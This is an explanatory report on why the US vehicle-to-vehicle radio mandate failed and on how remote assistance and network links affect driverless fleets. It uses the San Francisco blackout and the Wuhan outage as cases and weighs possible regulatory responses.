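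A car would have sent this message ten times a second in all directions, moving 1.7 metres between messages at 60 km/h. A receiver 300 metres away would have had to pick up more than 90 per cent of the messages. In heavy traffic, the radios would have reduced their power to avoid congesting the channel. Each radio would also have had to check up to 5,500 incoming messages a second, the number 550 cars would send, and identify implausible ones, such as those reporting a speed above 252 km/h.

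### Crashes that sensors cannot see coming

Cameras, radar and laser sensors need a clear line of sight, but a radio signal can pass around a corner or another vehicle. Two cars that are each 200 metres from a right-angled junction are 283 metres apart, which is within the required range. At 60 km/h, they have 12 seconds before they meet. However, buildings may weaken the signal, and the range test in the draft standard uses an open track.

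NHTSA based its estimate of benefits on two kinds of warning that it thought only V2V could provide effectively. One warns a driver that a car is approaching on a crossing road. The other warns a driver who is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The crashes that these warnings address numbered 1.06 million a year, 19 per cent of all police-recorded crashes, and killed 2,372 people. The agency estimated from computer simulations that, if both cars had the equipment, the warnings would prevent 43 to 56 per cent of the crossing crashes and 37 to 63 per cent of the left-turn crashes.

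V2V can also reveal that a car hidden behind a lorry is braking hard. The agency left this out of its estimate because it could not credit the warning with preventing any particular crash. It also left out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. The radio cannot help a driver who runs off an empty road, because there is no other car to send a message.

### The adoption arithmetic

If a share *p* of cars has the radio and cars meet at random, the chance that both cars in an encounter have it is *p* × *p*, or *p*²:

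| Cars with the radio | Two-car encounters that benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% |

The owner of an equipped car benefits only in encounters with other equipped cars, which are a share *p* of the total, so the first buyer gets nothing. Later buyers get half of the benefit they create, because each crash they avoid also spares the owner of the other car. Economists call this a network externality, and NHTSA gave it as a main reason for a mandate. A carmaker whose cars make up 15 per cent of those on the road could fit the radio to all of them and still cover only about 2 per cent of encounters.

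Even a mandate works slowly, because it applies only to new cars. NHTSA's forecast was slower still, because the radio would be compulsory but the software that warns the driver would be optional. Let *r* be the share of cars with a radio and *a* the share that also have the software. In a left-turn encounter, the turning car needs both and the other car needs only a radio, which gives *r* × *a*. In a crossing encounter, both cars need radios, but it is enough to warn either driver. The share is therefore *r*² less the encounters in which neither car has the software, (*r* − *a*)², or 2*ra* − *a*². These formulas closely reproduce the figures that NHTSA published:

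| Year | Cars with a radio | Cars that also have the software | Crossing encounters covered | Left-turn encounters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 56% | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| 2035 | 78% | 61% | 58% | 47% |
| 2040 | 91% | 81% | 82% | 74% |

In 2026, the sixth year of the planned mandate, the warnings would have covered about 5 per cent of crossing encounters and 3 per cent of left turns.

### What Standard No. 150 would have required

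NHTSA began work on the rule by asking for comments in a notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014). In its 2017 proposal, it assumed a final rule in 2019. Half of each maker's new cars would have needed the radio in model year 2021, three quarters in 2022 and all in 2023.

The radio was to use dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a variant of Wi-Fi designed for vehicles. It would send messages on Channel 172, in the 5.9 GHz band, at 6 megabits per second. The proposal let makers use another technology only if it met the same performance requirements and could exchange messages with DSRC radios.

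The draft was much less complete on security. A car that brakes because of a false message could cause a crash, so receivers need a way to tell genuine messages from fakes. NHTSA preferred digital signatures backed by a national system of certificates, but it also asked for comments on a looser rule and on having no such requirement. In the draft text, the clauses on signatures, changing certificates and protecting the hardware were still blank.

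NHTSA estimated the cost at about $135 to $300 per vehicle, depending mainly on whether a car needed one radio or two. It projected that by 2051 the rule would prevent 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year, worth $53 billion to $71 billion. Total benefits would overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032. These estimates depended on manufacturers choosing to add the warning software, which the agency expected because it would cost very little once the radio was installed. NHTSA considered requiring the two warnings, which would have brought the benefits sooner at almost the same cost, but it did not yet have adequate tests and feared frequent false alarms.

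The estimate also left out the value of the radio band. In a separate calculation, NHTSA valued the single 10 MHz channel the messages needed at $19 billion to $34 billion up to 2050, based on what Wi-Fi might earn there. At the same rate, the whole 75 MHz then reserved for road transport would be worth about $140 billion to $255 billion, which helps to explain why others wanted it. NHTSA argued that this kind of figure overstates the loss, since other transport services could use the rest of the band and some sharing with Wi-Fi might be possible.

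The agency received 492 comments. Most organisations supported a mandate, while most private citizens who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or the effects of radio waves on their health.

### The rival radio and the lost band

While NHTSA was considering the comments, a competitor to DSRC called cellular V2X (C-V2X) gained support. C-V2X is based on mobile phone technology, but cars can use it to send messages directly to each other without a phone mast. DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot decode each other's signals, even if both carry the same basic safety message.

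The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, decided the contest. *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) recounts that the FCC reserved the band for road transport in 1999. In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz, which included Channel 172, to indoor Wi-Fi and similar devices. It kept the upper 30 MHz for transport and required the remaining transport services to switch to C-V2X. It reasoned that the expected DSRC services had not appeared in 20 years, that other technologies could provide or already provided the same safety features, and that faster Wi-Fi would benefit the public. ITS America, an association for transport technology, and the state highway officials' association challenged the reallocation of the 45 MHz in court but lost in 2022.

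That left NHTSA with a draft standard for an obsolete radio on a channel that cars could no longer rely on. In its withdrawal notice, NHTSA cited the new technology and the new rules for the band. It still considered the technology promising, but said it needed significant analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate.

At first, companies and public agencies could install C-V2X only under temporary waivers, which the FCC began granting in April 2023. Applicants that year included state and local transport departments, equipment manufacturers and an automated vehicle company, according to the FCC (2023). The FCC issued permanent rules in November 2024. ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) welcomed them because they allow full deployment without waivers. Equipment authorised under the waivers can stay in use, according to *5.9 GHz Second Report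 and Order* (2025) by 5GAA, an industry group that promotes C-V2X. The remaining DSRC services must shut down on 14 December 2026, according to the FCC.

Anyone in the United States who sends safety messages in this band will then have to use C-V2X, but no federal standard requires a car to have a radio. NHTSA considered and rejected a similar option in 2017, an "if-equipped" standard that would have applied only to makers that chose to fit V2V. The agency thought that too few makers would fit it, and that those that did would start with their most expensive models.

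### Europe's rejected radio standard

The European Commission tried the "if-equipped" approach in 2019. On 13 March it adopted a delegated regulation, a detailed rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. The regulation set conditions for equipment that companies chose to sell, but did not require any car to have a radio. For short-range messages it specified ITS-G5, the European counterpart of DSRC. The Commission promised to review the rule as other technologies matured, but those technologies would have had to work with the ITS-G5 equipment already on the road.

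Volkswagen supported the Wi-Fi-based radio, while BMW and Deutsche Telekom wanted to allow the cellular one too. The Parliament let the regulation pass in April, but the Council objected in July, and the regulation never took effect. In October 2020 the Commission reserved a band for road safety messages throughout the European Union without choosing between the two radios.

Making the equipment voluntary did not avoid the dispute over which type of radio to specify. If a rule requires everyone who chooses to install the equipment to use one type, a company that has invested in the other loses almost as much as it would under a mandate, because those buyers are its only customers.

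### Choosing too early or never reaching the numbers

If NHTSA had kept to its timetable, about 68 million American vehicles would have had DSRC radios by 2025. At $135 to $300 each, the radios would have cost roughly $9 billion to $20 billion. If the FCC had still switched the band to C-V2X, all of them would soon have to stop transmitting. Writing detailed rules early carries this risk, and it is worse for radios than for most parts. Unlike an outdated brake, which still stops its car, an outdated radio becomes useless once new cars can't receive its signals.

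However, the FCC might not have acted as it did if a mandate had already put DSRC in millions of cars, since one of its reasons was that hardly anyone used DSRC. DSRC failed partly because NHTSA did not require it, so its failure is weak evidence that the agency would have chosen a bad technology. The more certain lesson is that one part of government should not require equipment that depends on a radio band while another part can take the band away.

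The adoption arithmetic shows the opposite danger, and carmakers' behaviour in the United States fits it. General Motors put DSRC in one Cadillac saloon model in 2017. Toyota announced plans in 2018 to start fitting DSRC to its American cars in 2021, but suspended them a year later. By then the future of the band was also in doubt, so the lack of other equipped cars was not the only deterrent.

In Europe, Volkswagen fitted ITS-G5 radios as standard to the Golf it launched in late 2019. A very large maker can do this because its own cars will at least meet and communicate with one another, and it may hope that rivals will adopt the same radio. But Volkswagen is an exception, and even its first buyers paid for a radio that had almost nothing to communicate with.

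### Why a general duty to communicate fails

A government could try to avoid choosing a radio by writing a functional rule, such as "A vehicle shall be able to warn nearby vehicles of danger." One maker could comply by using DSRC and another by using C-V2X. Both could show in a test that their own cars warn each other, but neither maker's cars could warn the other's.

A general rule on braking does not have this problem. If one car detects a pedestrian with cameras and another with radar, each can stop on its own, and neither maker needs to know how the other's system works. With radio, each maker's choice affects whether the other's equipment works at all. Makers therefore have to agree on at least five things:

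- what the message contains and in what units
- which radio technology carries it
- which channel it uses
- how often cars send it and how far it must reach
- how a receiver checks that it is genuine

A rule that leaves out any of these may leave cars unable to use each other's messages. For example, the looser security option in NHTSA's proposal would have required only that a receiver could reasonably confirm that a message came from a single valid device and had not changed on the way. If two carmakers used different kinds of signature, each maker's cars could meet that requirement among themselves and still reject every message from the other's cars.

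Standards bodies outside government can supply the details of a regulation. NHTSA took much of the message content from voluntary SAE International standards, and the industry had largely agreed on it. Engineers also wrote two good standards for the radios, but companies that had invested in one had little reason to accept the other. In the United States, a regulator had to choose between the two standards.

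General rules for automated vehicles tend to leave out V2X, partly because they set out what a vehicle must achieve and how one vehicle can demonstrate it. NHTSA noted that Standard No. 150 would have been its first standard in which vehicles relied on information from other vehicles. NHTSA could still have tested one car at a time, but only because the draft specified the signal so exactly that a recording device 300 metres away could stand in for other cars.

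### Do driverless cars need it?

Driverless services already operate without V2X, so rule-makers may be right to leave it out of their rules. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and most of the difference comes from junctions, where NHTSA expected V2V to help most. The two warnings in NHTSA's estimate were meant for people who fail to notice a car or misjudge its speed. An ADS that monitors every direction at once can avoid many of those crashes with its own sensors.

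Partial adoption also limits how an ADS can use messages. If 90 per cent of cars had radios, one approaching car in ten would still send no messages, and neither would most pedestrians. An ADS at a blind corner therefore could not assume the road was clear because it had received no messages. It would have to slow down as if it had no radio and use any messages as an extra warning. Messages would allow it to go faster only once nearly everything on the road was sending them.

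In July 2026 NHTSA complained that driverless cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking crews. A radio message could have described such a scene, but the message proposed in 2017 flagged emergency vehicles only while they were moving, so a police car parked at a scene would not have sent the flag. The standard did not cover fire engines because they were too heavy. The mandate would have helped driverless cars make way for an approaching police car, but it would have done less to keep them out of emergency scenes.

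Roadworks and emergency scenes stay in place for minutes or months, so a warning about them does not have to arrive within a tenth of a second. An ordinary mobile network can deliver it without a special radio in every car, provided that road crews and fleets agree in detail on a data format.

China is testing a more ambitious approach. In July 2024 five ministries selected 20 cities for a programme of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", planned to run until the end of 2026. The cities install radios and sensors beside the road, connect traffic lights, and combine the data on a city-wide platform. All vehicles in the trials must have C-V2X equipment, and the target is to fit it to half of new buses, taxis and other public vehicles.

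Roadside sensors make radio warnings useful when fewer cars have radios. If a camera at a junction detects both approaching cars and a roadside radio transmits the warning, only one of the cars needs a receiver. With 10 per cent of cars equipped, the chance that at least one of two cars can receive the warning is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when both need radios. The roadside equipment can also report pedestrians and old cars that have no radio. However, the city has to pay for and maintain the equipment at each junction, and cars get no help from it at other junctions.

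The Chinese targets for vehicles count equipment, so meeting them would not show that the roads are safer. Chinese driverless cars also do not depend on connected roads. WeRide, a Chinese company, began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, far outside the programme. This supports the view that connected roads can help driverless cars but are not required for using them.

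India is also moving towards C-V2X, mainly to reduce crashes among ordinary drivers. In June 2026 it opened the 5.9 GHz band to C-V2X without requiring licences (Business Today, *Govt wants smarter, safer roads and connected vehicles*, 2026). In August India published draft plans for introducing V2V and C-V2X, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

The United States, China and India all back C-V2X, so a government issuing a mandate today would be less likely to choose the losing technology than NHTSA was in 2017. Some risk would remain because current equipment uses fourth-generation mobile technology, and standards bodies have been developing a fifth-generation version. A mandate would have to specify which generation cars must use and whether new radios must be able to communicate with old ones.

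## Remote assistance and network links in driverless fleets

A robotaxi does not need radio contact with other cars, but it is usually connected to its operating company over a mobile network. The company uses this link to answer a car's requests for advice and to send it new maps, road closures and areas to avoid. It can also order one car or the whole fleet to pull over, and its staff can talk to passengers, police and firefighters through the link.

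If the network link fails or no remote assistant answers, a driverless car may have no better option than to stop. One stopped car is a nuisance, but several hundred stopping for the same reason can delay a city's ambulances. Regulators can easily miss this risk if the rules assess vehicles only one at a time.

### Four kinds of remote support

In October 2026 Britain sent a paper on remote support to the UN group that drafts the rules for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper sorts terms for remote support into four categories. The last column of the table applies the categories to an invented case of a robotaxi stopped at a traffic light that has lost power.

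| Category | What remote staff do | At the dark traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disable ADS features until they withdraw the order | Stop the whole fleet from driving itself while engineers fix a fault |
| Remote fleet management | Observe the vehicles without driving them | Notice that the car has not moved for three minutes |
| Remote assistance | Give information while the ADS goes on driving | Confirm that the car may cross |
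| Remote driving | Perform the driving task | Steer the car across |

Remote driving, remote assistance and termination orders put different demands on the network. Remote driving needs video with very little delay, because a car at 30 km/h moves more than 8 metres in a second. Remote assistance can take longer, provided the car waits somewhere safe. A termination order has to reach every car, and sending one by mistake could strand the whole fleet.

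Existing laws classify remote operations differently. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also includes customer support and dispatching in "remote operations support", and it lets a remote assistant tell a car to fall back to a safe stop. An order to stop could therefore count as assistance in California but, if it also disables the ADS, as termination under the British scheme.

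### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

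The day can be reconstructed from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Waymo (2026) filed one, and SFMTA wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals |
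| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for a burning building, and dispatchers tell companies to avoid the area; a Waymo car later blocks one of the crews |
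| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

The reports peaked after the suspension, presumably because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking place. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

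Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car in at most about 64 cases. Waymo points out that some of the stops were ordinary delays in heavy traffic. The company released these totals voluntarily, three weeks after claiming at a hearing that the figures were confidential (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

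The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says the 42 incidents are an undercount because city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also acknowledges that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, which by itself brought a surge of emergency calls.

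### Lost link or too few answers?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so a lost connection between the cars and their remote assistants was an obvious possible cause of the traffic jams. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considers that explanation and two others: the cars might have rejected the assistants' recommendations, or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle.

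Waymo attributes the stoppages to a backlog of requests. That fits the figures better than a general loss of contact, since nearly all the cars eventually drove on, although some may have lost their connection for a while. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that it was an operational management failure rather than a software failure. His account seems right but incomplete. The cars mostly recognised the dark signals, and the company took almost an hour after the surge in requests to suspend the service, but making a car wait in the road for an answer was still a design decision.

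According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo acknowledged at a later hearing that the surge also slowed answers on the emergency hotline. The same problem that blocked roads therefore delayed dispatchers trying to report them. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem that day only after the mayor sent a text message.

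### A queue with a common cause

A hypothetical company has 800 robotaxis. On an ordinary day, each sends a request for advice once every 100 minutes on average, which makes 8 requests a minute across the fleet. An assistant needs half a minute to answer one, so eight assistants can answer 16 a minute, twice the average demand. If the requests are independent, more than 16 arrive in only about one minute in 270, and the staff soon clear any backlog.

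Then the traffic lights fail across the city. Each car reaches a dark junction every two minutes. It crosses nine out of ten without help and requests confirmation at the tenth, so it sends one request every 20 minutes. The fleet now sends 40 requests a minute, not counting the ordinary ones, but the staff can still answer only 16.

A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue grows more slowly as more cars stop. When *n* cars are waiting, the rest send (800 − *n*) / 20 requests a minute. The queue stops growing when that rate falls to 16 a minute, at *n* = 480.

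| Time since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 190 | 12 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 370 | 23 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 460 | 29 minutes |
| Long run | 480 | 30 minutes |

Sixty per cent of the fleet ends up stopped in the road, even though the software handles 90 per cent of junctions unaided. The result would be worse on real streets, because stopped cars hold up the traffic behind them. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free the blocking cars first. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival could waste time on cars that have no room to move.

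A company that plans only for independent requests also becomes more exposed, as it grows, to events that affect every car at once. When requests average 8 a minute, the standard deviation is about 2.8, or 35 per cent of the average. At 80 a minute it is about 8.9, or 11 per cent. A larger fleet therefore seems to need fewer spare staff per car, and a manager who cuts them will see no harm until such an event happens.

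Doubling the staff to 16 would reduce the long-run queue to 160 cars and the wait to 5 minutes. Having the cars request help at only one dark junction in fifty would be more effective. The fleet would then send 8 requests a minute, which the original eight assistants could handle. But this is safe only if the cars can navigate the other junctions without help.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there can attribute dark signals to the power cut and ask for confirmation less often. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. However, the mark has to reach the cars over the same network, so it may arrive too late if the power cut disables the phone masts first.

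At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company could also add remote assistants as demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Extra staff would have to start within minutes to help much, because in the example 190 cars are already waiting after ten minutes. A city supervisor asked why San Francisco should rely on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference in December, which is plausible if the problem was the length of the queue.

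Waymo and city officials agreed at the hearing that emergency crews have to move disabled cars too often, but they disagree about regulation. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that become stricter as a fleet grows. It also wants companies to consult local agencies on these plans and test them in joint exercises, on the road if an agency requests it.

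### Wuhan and a second jam in San Francisco

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping on roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

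GDN Online reports that police said no one was injured and passengers could get out, though some hesitated because of heavy traffic. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger surnamed Lu described spending nearly two hours in a car in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. The car's screen showed a number to call for help, but the system cut off each call automatically.

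Police blamed a "system failure" but were still investigating its cause, so the fault could have been in the network, a central computer or the cars' own software. It seems to have affected many cars directly, whereas in San Francisco the cars got stuck one by one as their requests piled up. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) suggests that companies may find such failures harder to deal with than isolated accidents.

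China responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Such a freeze keeps fleets from growing while officials investigate, but it affects every company, including those whose cars kept running.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes another jam in the city, in which Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in early July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The jam had nothing to do with requests for advice, and a remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery.

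### Matters missing from the UN texts

On 13 May 2026, six weeks before the UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185, its working group listed topics for later work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list includes remote assistance, connectivity and external signals to road users, which the first texts did not address. The drafters therefore knowingly left these gaps. That was defensible, since waiting would have delayed everything else, but it means that countries will start approving driverless vehicles without common requirements on remote staff.

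In October, several members proposed ways to fill the gaps. Britain wants the group to agree on its four categories and their definitions first, then add them to the regulation without new requirements. Later requirements might cover what an ADS must do when the remote support it expects does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars at the dark junctions.

The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also proposed dividing responsibilities between the manufacturer, which designs the vehicle, and the operator, which runs the service. This division matters for remote assistance because an operator that buys robotaxis from a manufacturer may hire the assistants itself.

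Japan proposed a marker lamp that would show when the ADS is driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the lamp would be compulsory at the front and rear and would shine steadily. About 70 per cent of respondents to surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside. A firefighter who saw the lamp would know not to look for a driver, but would still need someone to move the car.

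None of these proposals appears to set a maximum delay or a minimum reliability for the link. Britain also pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provision for recording remote terminations. After a stoppage like Wuhan's, such a record would show whether the company had ordered the cars to stop.

### Does a general duty already cover these failures?

Defenders of the UN approach can answer that the regulation already forbids unreasonable risk and unreasonable disruption of traffic. A competent assessor would ask what happens when the network fails or when hundreds of cars need remote assistance at once, and could reject a safety case that does not address these situations. A general duty also covers causes nobody thought to list, such as flat batteries in a traffic jam.

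General powers can also work after the event. At the end of November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). No federal standard covers either fault. But a recall comes only after cars have made mistakes on the road, and is better suited to correcting software than to making a company keep enough staff on duty.

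The general duty is weaker at prevention, partly because stopping usually counts as the safe choice. A car that waits at a dark junction avoids a collision, so an assessor who looks at one car alone may find nothing wrong. Smith has argued for four years that SAE International should set a minimum for what it calls a "minimal risk condition", the stable state a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3 rather than Level 4.

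The authority also approves a type of vehicle, but the length of the queue depends on how many cars the company runs and how many assistants are on shift. If a company doubles its fleet and keeps the same eight assistants, the risk rises even though no vehicle has changed. Australia's National Transport Commission wrote in 2024 that remote operation may need measures beyond those planned for ADS safety, such as requirements for the companies, the individual operators and the places where they work. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, responded to the blackout by calling for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

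The vagueness of "unreasonable" also matters for remote assistance. Waymo saw nothing in the blackout that called for a new rule, while an ambulance in the city arrived 40 minutes late. The duty probably covers such failures in principle, but it gives a company little idea of how many assistants to hire.

### California's limits

California has specific requirements. Since 1 July 2026, companies running light driverless vehicles have had to certify that they meet several conditions in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

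- Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, at all hours when the vehicle is on a public road.
- An official standing near the vehicle can reach those staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
- The staff can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.

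The company must have a backup network, monitor the connection continuously, and describe what the vehicle can do if the connection fails or deteriorates. The California DMV also sets qualifications and training for remote staff, according to its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The phone clause is a functional rule with an exact limit, since it sets how quickly staff must answer but lets the company decide how many to have.

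Officials had evidently seen the risk to emergency crews before the blackout, its worst example, because they were already working on these rules. The California DMV published its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) in April of that year. The 30-second limit comes from a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026).

If the limits had applied in December 2025, Waymo would have broken the one on phone calls, and nobody would have needed to debate whether 53 minutes was reasonable. The two-minute limit might have helped the blocked fire crew less, because it applies to sending the instruction. A car waiting for confirmation at a junction might receive the instruction and still not move.

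These clauses also do not limit how long a car may wait for advice. The hypothetical company could assign a separate team to the emergency phone, answer every call in 20 seconds and still leave 480 cars standing in the road. Ambulance crews would get each car moved sooner, but buses and other drivers would be no better off. In December, a Waymo car delayed one city bus or tram behind it by 41 minutes.

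A regulator could close this gap without prescribing equipment or staff numbers. It might require a company to show, in an exercise, that 95 per cent of its cars can clear the traffic lanes within five minutes when the link is down or requests rise fivefold. The company could comply by adding staff, reducing requests or improving how its cars park themselves. The figures here are invented, and choosing good ones would require data on how long real stops last and where they happen. Waymo reports such details to the commission but claims they are confidential, so San Francisco still cannot see them.
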